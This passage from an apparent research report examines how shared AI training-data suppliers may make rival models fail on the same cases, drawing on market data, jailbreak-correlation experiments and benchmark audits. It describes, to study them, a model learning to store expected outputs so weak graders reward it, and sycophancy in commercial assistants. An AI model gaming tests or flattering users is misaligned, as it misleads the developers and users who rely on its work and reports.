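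Chinese sales matter because they may involve the same products. ChinaTalk reported that suppliers may adapt or reuse environments, and Forbes described standardized datasets that a supplier can offer to several buyers. A lab with $83 million to spend has more reason to accept ready-made data than one with $1 billion. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk calls resold datasets these firms' most profitable product, but it is a minor source for so broad a claim. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, attacked Mercor for its Chinese sales, and that Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

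Checking an American model's answer against a Chinese model's provides less independent confirmation if both developers trained on the same environments, because the models may then make the same mistakes. The overlap may grow, since Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year to win clients that include Chinese developers, as Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. It could also end abruptly, since US policymakers can use existing law to stop sales to Chinese developers, as Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*.

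### Licensed archives

The trade in archives is separate, with different sellers and a different kind of overlap. Reddit licenses its users' posts to Google and OpenAI. According to press reports collected by Cen and colleagues, the OpenAI deal is worth around $70 million and both deals expire in 2027. Reddit has also announced that any commercial use of its data needs a license. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, announced deals with Google and OpenAI in 2024.

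An archive is the clearest example of a shared dataset, because its owner has only one set of records to sell. But archives probably add little to the similarity between models. A site's posts are a small part of a corpus of trillions of tokens, and many were on the open web for years before the owner began charging, so developers who never signed a license may hold old copies. A license also doesn't prove that a developer trained on the material. One report describes OpenAI's agreement with Reddit as giving OpenAI's products real-time access to posts, which a chatbot can look up without having trained on them.

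Practice tasks that suppliers such as Ooak make from company records are a more serious source of overlap, because every buyer of a task gets the same answer key.

### Market share and supplier reach

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every seller's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000. Four suppliers with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% score 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

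Regulators use the index because a seller with a large share can raise prices. How far a bad answer key spreads depends on how many customers receive it, which the index does not measure. The table shows three invented markets, each with ten developers that have equal budgets and one model apiece.

| How the ten developers buy | HHI | Reach of the largest supplier | Reach of the smallest supplier | Pairs of developers with a supplier in common |
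|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each uses one of four suppliers, which have 4, 3, 2 and 1 customers | 3,000 | 40% | 10% | 22% |
| Each splits its budget 40/30/20/10 among the same four | 3,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Each buys equally from the same 100 suppliers | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two markets have the same index, but in the second even the supplier with a 10% share supplies data to every model. In the third, an antitrust regulator would see healthy competition, but any one of the hundred small firms could put a fault into all ten models.

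A developer that divides its orders among several suppliers to avoid depending on one can increase its overlap with rivals. Suppose there are 20 equal suppliers and each developer picks five at random. Each supplier then reaches only about a quarter of the models, but any two developers have an 81% chance of sharing at least one supplier, and they share 1.25 on average. The overlap between real developers is probably higher, because they talk to the same investors and researchers and hear about the same promising start-ups.

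Supplier reach ignores how much data each supplier provides. A firm that provides one in a thousand of a model's tasks counts the same as a firm that provides half of them. Reach sets an upper limit on how many models a fault could affect, but the effect on each may be close to nothing. In the third market, each supplier provides only 1% of what a developer buys, so most faults would do less damage to any one model than in the first.

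### A map of the AI supply chain

Nobody has measured supplier reach directly. In November 2026, Cen and colleagues published the largest attempt to map who supplies whom. They began with 36 model developers and ran automated Google searches for news of each one's deals, month by month from November 2022. They then used a language model to extract relationships between organizations, such as investments and sales, from more than 13,000 documents. After removing duplicates and rarely mentioned names, they had 4,520 organizations and 37,472 links. They checked 50 random entries by hand and confirmed 45 in full. One had a wrong detail, and they could not verify the other four, for reasons such as a missing page.

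The paper identifies 559 companies with data relationships, and the best-connected tenth account for 71% of the links. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all companies have equally many links and near 1 when a single company dominates, was 0.76. This was the lowest for any part of the network measured, compared with 0.87 for models and 0.88 for chips and computing. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), another measure of concentration, was about 260 on its usual 10,000-point scale, the level that 38 equally connected companies would produce.

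Taken at face value, these results are evidence against the first premise, since data looks less concentrated than the rest of the industry. But they are based on the number of links in public documents, so a $500 million contract can weigh the same as a small pilot project. Cen and colleagues say that weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration. The 559 companies also include buyers, not only sellers.

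The search method matters even more, because the researchers searched for developers by name and did not include Mercor, Surge or Scale. A supplier could enter the map only through an article about one of its customers, and customers seldom announce where they buy their training data. When the researchers ranked companies by how many links they have outside their own cluster, the top ten for data were Google, OpenAI, Snowflake, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic, Databricks, Amazon, Hugging Face and Nvidia. All ten were among the developers the researchers had searched for, and none is a specialist data supplier.

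The map can also be out of date, because it records each relationship as it stood when the source article came out. Its evidence that Scale serves Google and Microsoft comes from a June 2025 article about the Meta investment, which drove those customers away. The researchers warn that public documents omit private deals and that their sources are mostly in English, so the map is missing contracts under nondisclosure and much of the Chinese trade. The map is useful for finding documented links, which anyone can trace to a source, but the absence of a link is weak evidence that two companies do no business.

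### Three kinds of overlap

Even if every supplier's full customer list became public, the lists would not show what the customers share, which could be a dataset, a workforce or a test.

Developers that buy the same dataset receive the same errors. Products that could pass on errors this way include Halluminate's environments, the standardized datasets that Forbes described, and the "off-the-shelf data" that Mercor's website offers alongside its custom services. This kind of overlap is the most likely to produce identical wrong answers. It is also the easiest to detect, since two developers could find it in an afternoon by comparing files, though competitors have little reason to do so.

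Developers that share workers and guidelines receive different files that reflect similar habits. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), Mercor's chief executive writes that AI labs and other businesses "draw on the same expert network, evaluation methods, and post-training infrastructure". Foody presents this as an advantage, and it probably is one for quality. But if lawyers follow a guideline to prefer short answers, every customer's model will learn to leave out caveats, though each will learn this from different contracts. Subcontracting can extend this overlap to suppliers that look separate, so two developers could use different suppliers and still end up with the same workers. Huxiu describes a 5-million-yuan order in China that passed through several layers of subcontractors, with the workers at the bottom earning between 1.5 and 3 yuan per item.

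Shared test material correlates failures less directly. Developers use benchmark scores to help decide which version of a model to release and which data to buy next. If they all use one benchmark, they will all fix the faults it detects and keep the ones it misses. Knight and Leveson gave each of their 27 programs a different acceptance test to avoid this. Some suppliers now provide both training data and benchmarks. Mercor publishes the APEX family of benchmarks alongside its training data, and Huxiu reports that Chinese data companies create benchmarks and then sell developers "sprint packs" of practice questions from the same source. Scores on such benchmarks rise together whether or not the models improve at anything else.

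OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, and a check of 138 of its problems found substantial faults in 59.4% of them, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). Every developer that had used the benchmark to choose between models was relying partly on faulty scores.

### What keeps the overlap down

Suppliers often sell a dataset to only one developer. The labs abandoned Scale because their orders revealed what they were working on, which implies that different labs ordered different data. Developers also pay several times the usual price for exclusivity, and Huxiu reports exclusive buyouts in China. This is a strong objection to the idea that all leading models train on the same files. It is a weaker objection to the idea that their data comes from the same workers and guidelines, because an exclusive contract covers the finished data and not the people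 who made it.

New suppliers appear often, and starting one is cheap. *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate* (Dina, 2026) reports that Ooak passed $100 million in annualized revenue on $3.7 million of early investment. In China, UniPat was less than a year old when it was reported to be negotiating at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with Alibaba and Tencent among the investors. With so many newcomers, it is hard for any supplier to keep a large market share. But the newcomers reduce supplier reach only if they serve different developers, and most of them pursue the same few. Larger firms also buy some of them. In July 2026, Mercor acquired Deeptune, whose team had spent two years building copies of hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practice on.

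Developers can also do without suppliers to some extent. Palazzolo writes in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* that data labeling companies are "not absolutely crucial" and that customers have sometimes cut their spending. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* argues instead that firms like Mercor, Surge and Turing are key to improving the models, and the firms' 2026 sales support that view for now. Mercor expects to depend less on the labs, with less than a third of its revenue coming from them by 2030. That forecast comes from material for investors, who worry about a company with so few large customers. It also assumes rapid growth in sales to other businesses, so even if it proves right, the labs could be buying as much from Mercor as they do today.

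Synthetic data seems the most promising way to rely on fewer suppliers, since a developer can generate it with its own model. But if several developers use the same outside model, that model becomes a shared supplier with a wider reach than any staffing company. A developer that buys "expert" data may also be getting synthetic data without knowing it. In the subcontracted order that Huxiu describes, workers labeled the first 5% carefully and the remaining 95% was padding.

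### What outsiders cannot see

To measure supplier reach, a researcher would need to know which datasets went into every deployed model, who made each dataset, and which tests developers used to judge the result. Only a little of this information is public. Mercor's list for investors names companies but not models, and doesn't separate training data from evaluation, so it can't show that any particular version of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini was trained on Mercor's work. No developer has published the proportion of its post-training data that comes from each supplier. No large supplier has published how much of its revenue comes from selling the same product more than once, which would do most to confirm or weaken the first premise.

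Each developer could fill in its own row of that table, except for any subcontractors it doesn't know about. Suppliers could use their sales records to show in their own columns who bought their data, but they may not know which models those customers trained with it.

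## Whether shared data makes models fail on the same cases

Complete sales records would show which developers bought the same data, but not whether that data makes their models fail together. Testing this requires comparing models that share data with otherwise identical models that don't. A few experiments approximate this comparison, all with small models and public data. Other studies compare the errors of commercial models, but these also differ in methods and ability, which makes the effect of shared data hard to isolate.

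### One training sample or several

In an early experiment in 2022, Bommasani and colleagues trained groups of classifiers on samples from a large dataset. In some groups every classifier learned from the same sample, and in others each had its own sample of the same size, with no overlap. All the samples came from one population, so the two kinds of group had almost identical error rates. They could differ much only in how many people every classifier in a group failed.

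The experiments used four kinds of classifier and three datasets, including 1,000 German loan contracts and census answers from 3.6 million Americans. Classifiers trained on the same sample generally failed the same people more often than those trained on separate samples. But sometimes separate samples led to as many cases where every classifier failed, or even more. Such cases are rare, so a handful can change the result. The difference also shrank as the samples grew, because classifiers learn nearly the same things from two large samples of one population.

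Training models on different datasets does not guarantee that they will make different errors. If two suppliers recruit similar experts and give them similar instructions, their datasets may be nearly interchangeable.

The experiment did not test the effect of errors in shared labels, because each classifier in a group predicted something different. With the census data, one predicted whether a person had work, another predicted income relative to the poverty line, and a third predicted whether the person had health insurance. The classifiers learned from descriptions of the same people but with different labels. Data suppliers also sell labels, so the experiment may understate how much sharing a supplier makes models fail on the same cases.

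Bommasani and colleagues also tested classifiers that shared a large pretrained model. For photographs they used CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on a huge collection of captioned images. Contrary to their expectations, classifiers built on CLIP had fewer errors in common than classifiers trained from scratch on a set of celebrity photos. They guess that the classifiers trained from scratch picked up quirks of the photo set, which CLIP's broader training suppressed. If so, a large and varied pretraining corpus gives some protection against the quirks of a small purchased dataset. Errors also coincided more when the researchers left the shared model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top than when they retrained the whole model.

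Gorbett and colleagues ran a similar test in their November 2026 paper. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to label claims true or false. Training two probes on separate halves of the examples, rather than on the same examples, reduced the correlation between their errors by 0.043 for one type of probe and did not reduce it for the other. The share of false claims that both probes labeled true did not change. The underlying language models stayed the same throughout, so this test shows only the effect of sharing data in a small final stage of training.

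### 150 small models from 25 datasets

In October 2026, Chang, Kuo and colleagues published a much larger experiment, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, on whether models' safeguards fail on the same prompts. They began with small language models, of one billion parameters each, which other researchers had pretrained on 25 different datasets, with three runs per dataset. The three runs used the same text and differed only in a random seed, which sets the model's starting state and the order in which it is trained on the text.

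Chang and colleagues then gave every model the same post-training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 finished models. They collected 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 test prompts and calculated how often each model's safeguards failed on each prompt. For every pair of models, they then measured how closely these failure rates matched across the prompts, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

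Two models from the same pretraining run correlated at 0.984 on average. Models from separate runs on the same dataset correlated at 0.811, and models from different datasets at 0.779. Using a separate run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the dataset lowered it by only another 0.032. The order of the three correlations was the same for all 25 datasets.

Repeating a training run did not exactly reproduce its failures. The researchers pretrained one model twice more from its original seed, and the resulting models correlated with the original and with each other at 0.844. Small differences in how the processors did the arithmetic were enough to change the course of training. Two developers who bought an identical pretraining corpus would therefore get models with noticeably different weaknesses.

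The dataset had more influence on how often the safeguards failed. It accounted for 49% of the variance between models in overall failure rate, with an uncertainty interval of 12% to 70%. The estimate fell to 23% when a second automatic judge assessed the answers. A supplier can therefore also increase joint failures by raising each model's error rate. If bad data doubles the error rates of two models whose errors are independent, they fail together four times as often, although their errors remain uncorrelated.

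The small effect of changing datasets may also be due to how similar the 25 datasets were. Several were mixtures or filtered versions of one another, and most of the text came from Common Crawl. The exception was a dataset that kept only the 3% of documents that an automatic filter scored highest. Models trained on it correlated at 0.794 with each other but at only 0.647 with models trained on the other datasets. For this dataset, sharing the text mattered almost as much as sharing a training run. Heavy selection may therefore affect a model more than the choice between ordinary web corpora does. However, this is only one case, and a version that kept the top 10% of documents showed no unusual effect.

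### What happened when the safety data changed

All 150 models behind these figures had identical post-training, including the same 110,800 safety examples that taught them when to refuse. This is like training every model on the same product from one data supplier. The correlation of 0.779 was therefore measured among models that already shared training data.

In an appendix, Chang and colleagues report what happened when they changed this shared part. They replaced the safety examples with the same number from other public datasets, left the rest of post-training alone, and retrained three of the pretrained models. The table compares models with the same safety data and models with different safety data. All of them used the same pretraining dataset. The last two columns divide the test prompts into those from a collection that had also supplied some of the original safety examples, and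 the rest. (The researchers had already removed test prompts that overlapped with the training examples.)

| Pretraining | Safety data | All prompts | From the collection behind some safety examples | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | Same | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| One run | Different | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Separate runs | Same | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Separate runs | Different | 0.470 | 0.339 | 0.684 |

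The researchers predicted that two models from the same pretraining run would still correlate above 0.811 after the change, but the correlation was 0.558. They now limit their conclusion about pretraining runs to models with the same post-training.

The two lower rows matter most for data suppliers, because competing developers pretrain their models separately. Sharing the safety data raised the correlation between separately pretrained models from 0.470 to 0.814, about ten times the average effect of sharing a pretraining dataset. The safety examples made up only 13% of the demonstrations in post-training and were very little text compared with the 100 billion tokens of pretraining.

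The effect was also much stronger on prompts that resembled the safety examples, where sharing the examples raised the correlation from 0.339 to 0.854. On the other prompts, it rose from 0.684 to 0.773. If purchased data works the same way, two models that learned contract law from one supplier might make the same mistakes about contracts but share few others. A general test with a few legal questions would hardly detect this overlap.

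This is the best experimental support for the second premise for curated data, but a change of supplier would probably have a smaller effect than this replacement did. The two sets of safety data taught different policies. The original set included 10,087 examples of the model refusing a harmless request, and the replacement had none. Two suppliers given the same instructions by a developer would presumably produce more similar data. On the other hand, all the models shared their preference data, so even the 0.470 figure comes from models with much in common. The comparison also covers only one alternative set of safety data, and only models far smaller than any a leading developer sells.

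### How often commercial models fail together

Researchers cannot retrain commercial models, but they can compare their answers. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compares systems that companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon sold between 2020 and 2022. The systems recognised spoken commands, judged the emotion in a face or decided whether a review was positive. On all eleven test datasets, the three systems for a task failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of spoken digits, their error rates were 22%, 26% and 47%. With independent errors, all three would have been wrong on 2.7% of the recordings, but all three were wrong on 12.9%.

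Language models that fail on the same question often give the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

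When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the others, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. They also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not all of the rejections were mistakes.

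On the first leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of the test. Such close agreement can hardly be an accident, but Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the two models. The companies might have shared a dataset or a supplier, or one might have built on the other's model, and outsiders can't tell which from the answers alone.

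Forecasting appears to provide even stronger evidence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to estimate the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three are in effect a single oracle with some noise.

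The 0.77 correlation is less remarkable than it looks, because both models' errors depend on the same outcome. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so errors can correlate even when forecasts are unrelated. If two people ignored the questions and each wrote down a random number between 0 and 1 for every question, and half of the events happened, their errors would correlate at 0.75. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research that may have measured errors differently. All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common fault.

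Gorbett and colleagues examined how much more independent a second opinion is when it comes from another company's model. They used probes to read the verdicts of 15 open models from five families, such as Llama and Qwen, on true-or-false claims. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. When the researchers compared only models of similar size, the drop in correlation was no longer statistically significant.

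Joint errors barely changed because both judges were fairly inaccurate, so chance alone would produce about half of the joint errors. Switching model families doesn't reduce that half. Lower correlation would help more with more accurate models. If two models were each wrong 5% of the time, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce joint errors from 1.96% to 1.49%, or by about a quarter.

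A model's family also doesn't reliably show whose data it learned from. Models from different families may share suppliers, and models from the same family share code, staff and often a starting model as well as data. These results therefore show only how much independence a user gains by changing developers.

### Explanations other than a shared supplier

The simplest alternative explanation is that some cases are hard for everyone. Toups and colleagues found support for this in photographs of faces whose expressions ten people had labelled. The more those people disagreed about an expression, the more often all three commercial systems got it wrong. They also compared two models that detect skin cancer with two dermatologists. On images that both dermatologists got right, the models failed together no more often than expected by chance. The dermatologists' mistakes coincided even more than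 the models' did.

Models' errors can correlate just because some items are harder than others, as in the earlier example of tax law questions. Toups and colleagues calculated that their results would be consistent with models failing independently if about a quarter of the items were roughly three and a half times as hard as average. Under those conditions, two models that are each wrong 10% of the time overall would be wrong on 35% of the hard items and about 1.7% of the rest. Both would fail on 3.1% of all items, about three times the 1% expected if every item were equally hard, and their errors would have a correlation of 0.23.

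Still, difficulty does not explain every shared failure, since the commercial systems also failed together on some faces that nearly all the human labellers agreed about. Difficulty can also result from a gap in the data, as when a question is hard for every model because none was trained on its topic. More data on that topic, from any supplier, would then make the question easier.

Wrong answer keys could also explain some shared errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models on a test of more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer that the key marked wrong. In six of those seven, the key was wrong or more than one answer was right, so near-unanimous agreement on a wrong answer is a good reason to check the key. But Bradley calls such cases exceptional. There were 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong,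 and on most of these the models did not all choose the same answer, though they still agreed much more than chance predicts.

Even a few errors in a test's answer key can make accurate models look more alike than they are. Suppose the key is wrong on 30 of 1,000 questions. Two strong models both get 60 other questions wrong and give the same wrong answer on half of them. They also both answer the 30 miskeyed questions correctly, which the test counts as identical mistakes. Their measured agreement on wrong answers is therefore 60 out of 90, or 67%, instead of 50%. For two weaker models that are both wrong on 400 questions and also agree on half, the measured agreement would be at most 53%.

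The most accurate models seem to agree most in their errors. On the leaderboard with 71 models, Kim and colleagues looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. A model one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer as the other model on about 5 more of every 100 such questions, and the increase was larger if both models were accurate. They also describe work by Goel and colleagues (2025), which found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a different measure that adjusts for accuracy and accounts for the probability a model gives each option.

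Bad answer keys could account for part of this trend, but models may also converge as they improve, because they make fewer stray errors and the questions they still miss are those with a plausible wrong answer. Evidence from the older commercial systems fits this explanation. Toups and colleagues found that when one of these systems improved, only 10% of its new successes were on items that both its rivals had failed, although such items made up 27% of its earlier failures. Amazon's system for judging reviews corrected 78 mistakes that its two rivals also made, but in the same year it began to misjudge 78 other reviews that both rivals already got wrong, so the number that all three misjudged did not fall.

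Models may also resemble each other because they learned from the same web pages. Spiro found that the topics on which the three models most overestimated the chance of a "yes" were largely those on which human forecasters had done the same before ChatGPT existed, with a correlation of 0.87. That suggests the models picked up mistaken beliefs from what people had written, but the comparison covers only five topics, so the match could be luck. Spiro also mentions training on human feedback and similar model design as possible causes, and does not try to separate them.

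Chang and colleagues found high correlations between models trained on different pretraining datasets, as one would expect if those datasets were all samples of the same web. But the correlation fell when they changed the safety data, so web text was not the only cause, at least for small models' safeguards.

Developers sometimes train on text written by other companies' models, which could pass mistakes from one model to the next. This might explain shared errors in a pair like text-unicorn and Palmyra, but the leaderboard study cannot test it. Copying could also hide a data supplier's role, since contractors who secretly use a chatbot may pass its errors on to customers' models.

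The regressions by Kim and colleagues give a rough idea of how much of the similarity could come from shared suppliers. Among questions that both models got wrong, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer on about 2 more in every 100 than models from different companies on one leaderboard, and 7 more on the other. Both figures are adjusted for accuracy, and the second is also adjusted for model design and size. Models from one company usually have far more training data in common than models that merely share a supplier, so it would be surprising if a shared supplier had a larger effect on a broad test. The effect could still be large in the supplier's own subject, as it was for prompts close to the shared safety examples.

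### The experiment that would isolate a supplier

None of these seven papers isolates the effect of a commercial supplier's data. The experiments that control what models share use public datasets, and the comparisons of commercial models don't identify the models' data suppliers. Toups and colleagues wanted to test whether shared training data explained their results, but couldn't because the companies disclose too little about their systems.

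A suitable experiment would need two suppliers, A and B. A developer would give both the same written brief, such as writing 4,000 questions on contract law with model answers and grading rubrics. The researchers would check that the suppliers did not use the same contractors, then randomly split each dataset in half. They would take three open models, each pretrained by a different company, and train a separate copy of each model on each of the four halves. Because results vary randomly between training runs, one copy per combination of model and half is not enough. Three copies per combination would require 36 models in total.

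The researchers would then compare only models that started from different pretrained models, as those of rival developers do.

| Training data of the two models | What they have in common |
|---|---|
| The same half of A's dataset | Brief, workers, guidelines and files |
| Different halves of A's dataset | Brief, workers and guidelines |
| One half from A, one from B | Brief only |

If models in the first row failed together more often than those in the second, the shared files would be responsible. A difference between the second and third rows would come from the supplier's workers and habits. The distinction matters in practice because exclusive contracts cover only the files. If all three rows gave the same result, the second premise would be false for suppliers of this kind.

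The test questions would have to come from someone other than the two suppliers, and independent experts would have to check the answer key, so that the test does not repeat a supplier's mistakes. Half the questions should cover contract law and half other subjects, to show whether any effect extends beyond contract law. The researchers should also report each model's accuracy, since better data would by itself reduce joint failures.

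A small effect would be easy to miss. Suppose two models are each wrong on 5% of 10,000 questions, and sharing a supplier raises their error correlation from 0.30 to 0.35. The number of questions both get wrong would rise from about 168 to 191. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size between two pairs of models, so detecting the effect would require averaging over many pairs.

The experiment may not be prohibitively expensive, because it requires no new pretraining. Mercor has already trained a version of Qwen on its own tasks. To run the experiment, it would have to train another version on a competitor's data, but neither company has much reason to agree to that. A developer that buys from both could run the experiment more easily, because it already owns both datasets and can train as many copies of a model as it likes.

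Scale AI's customers created something close to a natural experiment when they left in 2025. If Scale's data had been making their models alike, the models they trained afterwards should have become less similar, at least in the subjects that Scale's contractors had covered. Outsiders can't check this because they don't know which models were trained on Scale's data. Even the developers would find the comparison difficult, since some of them now share another supplier, Mercor.

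## How a supplier's error, bias or compromise reaches finished models

A fault in shared data reaches finished models only if it gets past everyone who checks the data and then survives the rest of training. The supplier's reviewers check a dataset first. The buyer may then inspect samples, filter the data with software and try it on a small model. The buyer also tests the finished model before release. A check that catches careless mistakes may not catch deliberate tampering or a preference that the supplier's whole workforce shares.

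### How one faulty grader rewards thousands of bad answers

A wrong label in a set of demonstrations gives a model one bad example to imitate. Among thousands of examples, this usually makes little difference if the others on the subject are right. A faulty automatic grader does more damage because the developer runs it on every attempt the model makes.

Suppose a developer buys 500 programming tasks whose graders all test each program on only a few inputs. A program can then pass by storing the expected outputs instead of solving the problem. At first the model takes this shortcut in 1% of its attempts, and its honest attempts pass 30% of the time. The developer collects 64 attempts at each task, trains the model to imitate the ones that pass, and repeats the process with the new model. Since the shortcut always passes, an attempt that uses it is 3.3 times as likely as an honest one to end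 up in the training data.

| Round | Attempts that take the shortcut | Attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 31% |
| 2 | 3% | 32% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |
| 4 | 27% | 49% |
| 5 | 55% | 69% |
| 6 | 81% | 86% |
| 7 | 93% | 95% |

In the first six rounds, the graders approve about 57,000 attempts that used the shortcut. The example assumes that the model reproduces the mix of attempts it trained on and never gets better at programming without the shortcut. Real training is more complicated, but it also makes whatever passes more common. The pass rate climbs from 31% to 95%, as it would if the model were learning to program.

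Four developers using the same tasks might not all get models with the same habit, because training can't reward a shortcut that a model never tries. But with 500 tasks and 64 attempts at each, a round has 32,000 attempts, so a model that takes the shortcut only once in 10,000 attempts would still take it about three times in the first round.

A developer can catch a grader that accepts bad solutions by reading attempts that passed, as Anthropic's reviewers did for Claude Opus 5, or by testing the model on problems with different graders. A grader that rejects good solutions is less dangerous because developers tend to discard tasks that no attempt passes.

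### Audits of two widely shared tests

Suppliers' training tasks are private, so the best public evidence on how many errors survive careful checking comes from benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, a model gets a description of a bug or missing feature in open-source software and has to change the code, which hidden tests then check. OpenAI introduced this version in 2024 to remove faulty problems from an older benchmark. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed sound.

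OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the review missed many serious faults, although three experts had approved every problem. At least six experienced software engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 problems. That percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about one in six of the 500 would be faulty.

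Most of the faults made the tests too strict. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required an implementation detail that the description did not specify. One problem's tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One of these problems came from a change that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library, and its tests checked all three fixes even though the description covered only one.

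A model can still learn from strict tests like these if it has seen the answer before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning named a parameter that the tests required but the description did not, and guessed which later release of the software had introduced it. If a developer had used the problem for training, the grader would have rewarded the model for remembering the software's history and rejected most solutions that didn't rely on that memory.

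SWE-bench Verified is evidence about quality control. It is a test set, not training data, so its errors did not directly teach any model to make mistakes. Commercial training tasks may be better or worse, but few are likely to get three independent expert reviews and then a second audit by six engineers.

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the data supplier Scale AI. It withdrew that advice after an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated these and marked 200 as broken. Engineers, with five reviewing each task, marked 249 as broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

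The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the models must have passed at least a third of those. Some of those passes were probably good solutions that happened to satisfy an overly strict test, and others may have been incomplete fixes that passed because the test was weak.

Weak tests are the more worrying fault for training. The engineers chose weak testing as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the AI agents chose it in 4.1%. The engineers may have been too severe, but if they were right, a developer that relied on AI reviewers alone would miss more than half of the graders that reward bad work. OpenAI is more hopeful, and concludes from the same audit that AI models now make such flaws much easier to find.

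### How a taste becomes a habit

Preference data can be biased even if nobody makes a mistake. If a worker prefers the more confident of two equally accurate answers, the record of that choice is correct, but it reflects the worker's taste rather than which answer is better.

Developers often use such records to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people will choose and gives each answer a score. They then train the language model to write answers with high scores, while a penalty discourages it from straying too far from how it wrote before. In the standard mathematical version of this method, the best possible result for two kinds of answer is

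new odds = old odds × (preference odds)^(1/β)

The preference odds are the odds that people choose the first kind over the second, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose workers choose the confident version of an answer 60% of the time, odds of 1.5 to 1, and the model originally sounds confident in half its answers. If β is 0.1, a common setting, the new odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model now sounds confident 98% of the time. If workers chose confident answers only 55% of the time, the figure would still be 88%. Developers usually stop well before this optimum, so real shifts are smaller, but training can still turn a slight preference among workers into a strong tendency in the model.

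Differences between individual workers tend to cancel out. If half of them choose confident answers 60% of the time and the other half choose cautious ones 60% of the time, confident answers are chosen half the time overall and the model's tone does not change. A supplier is most likely to pass on tastes that its workers share. They may share them because the supplier recruited similar people, gave them the same guidelines, or dropped those who disagreed with the rest.

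*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork. To check whether reward models were learning individual workers' quirks, the researchers divided the workers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by the workers they were trained on and 69.6% of choices by the workers left out, so they had learned mostly what the whole pool had in common. But OpenAI had picked these workers partly because they agreed with its own researchers, so a pool with different instructions might choose quite differently.

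The best-studied bias in preference data is towards sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They also found that, in preference data Anthropic had published, whether an answer matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose.

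Models from three rival developers were all sycophantic, and human preferences probably contributed to this. The problem could have arisen without a shared supplier, because people generally like others to agree with them, whoever employs them. Preferences were not the only cause, since some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning. Replacing one supplier with another would probably have changed little. The study did not compare suppliers, so it can't show how much bias is specific to one firm's workers.

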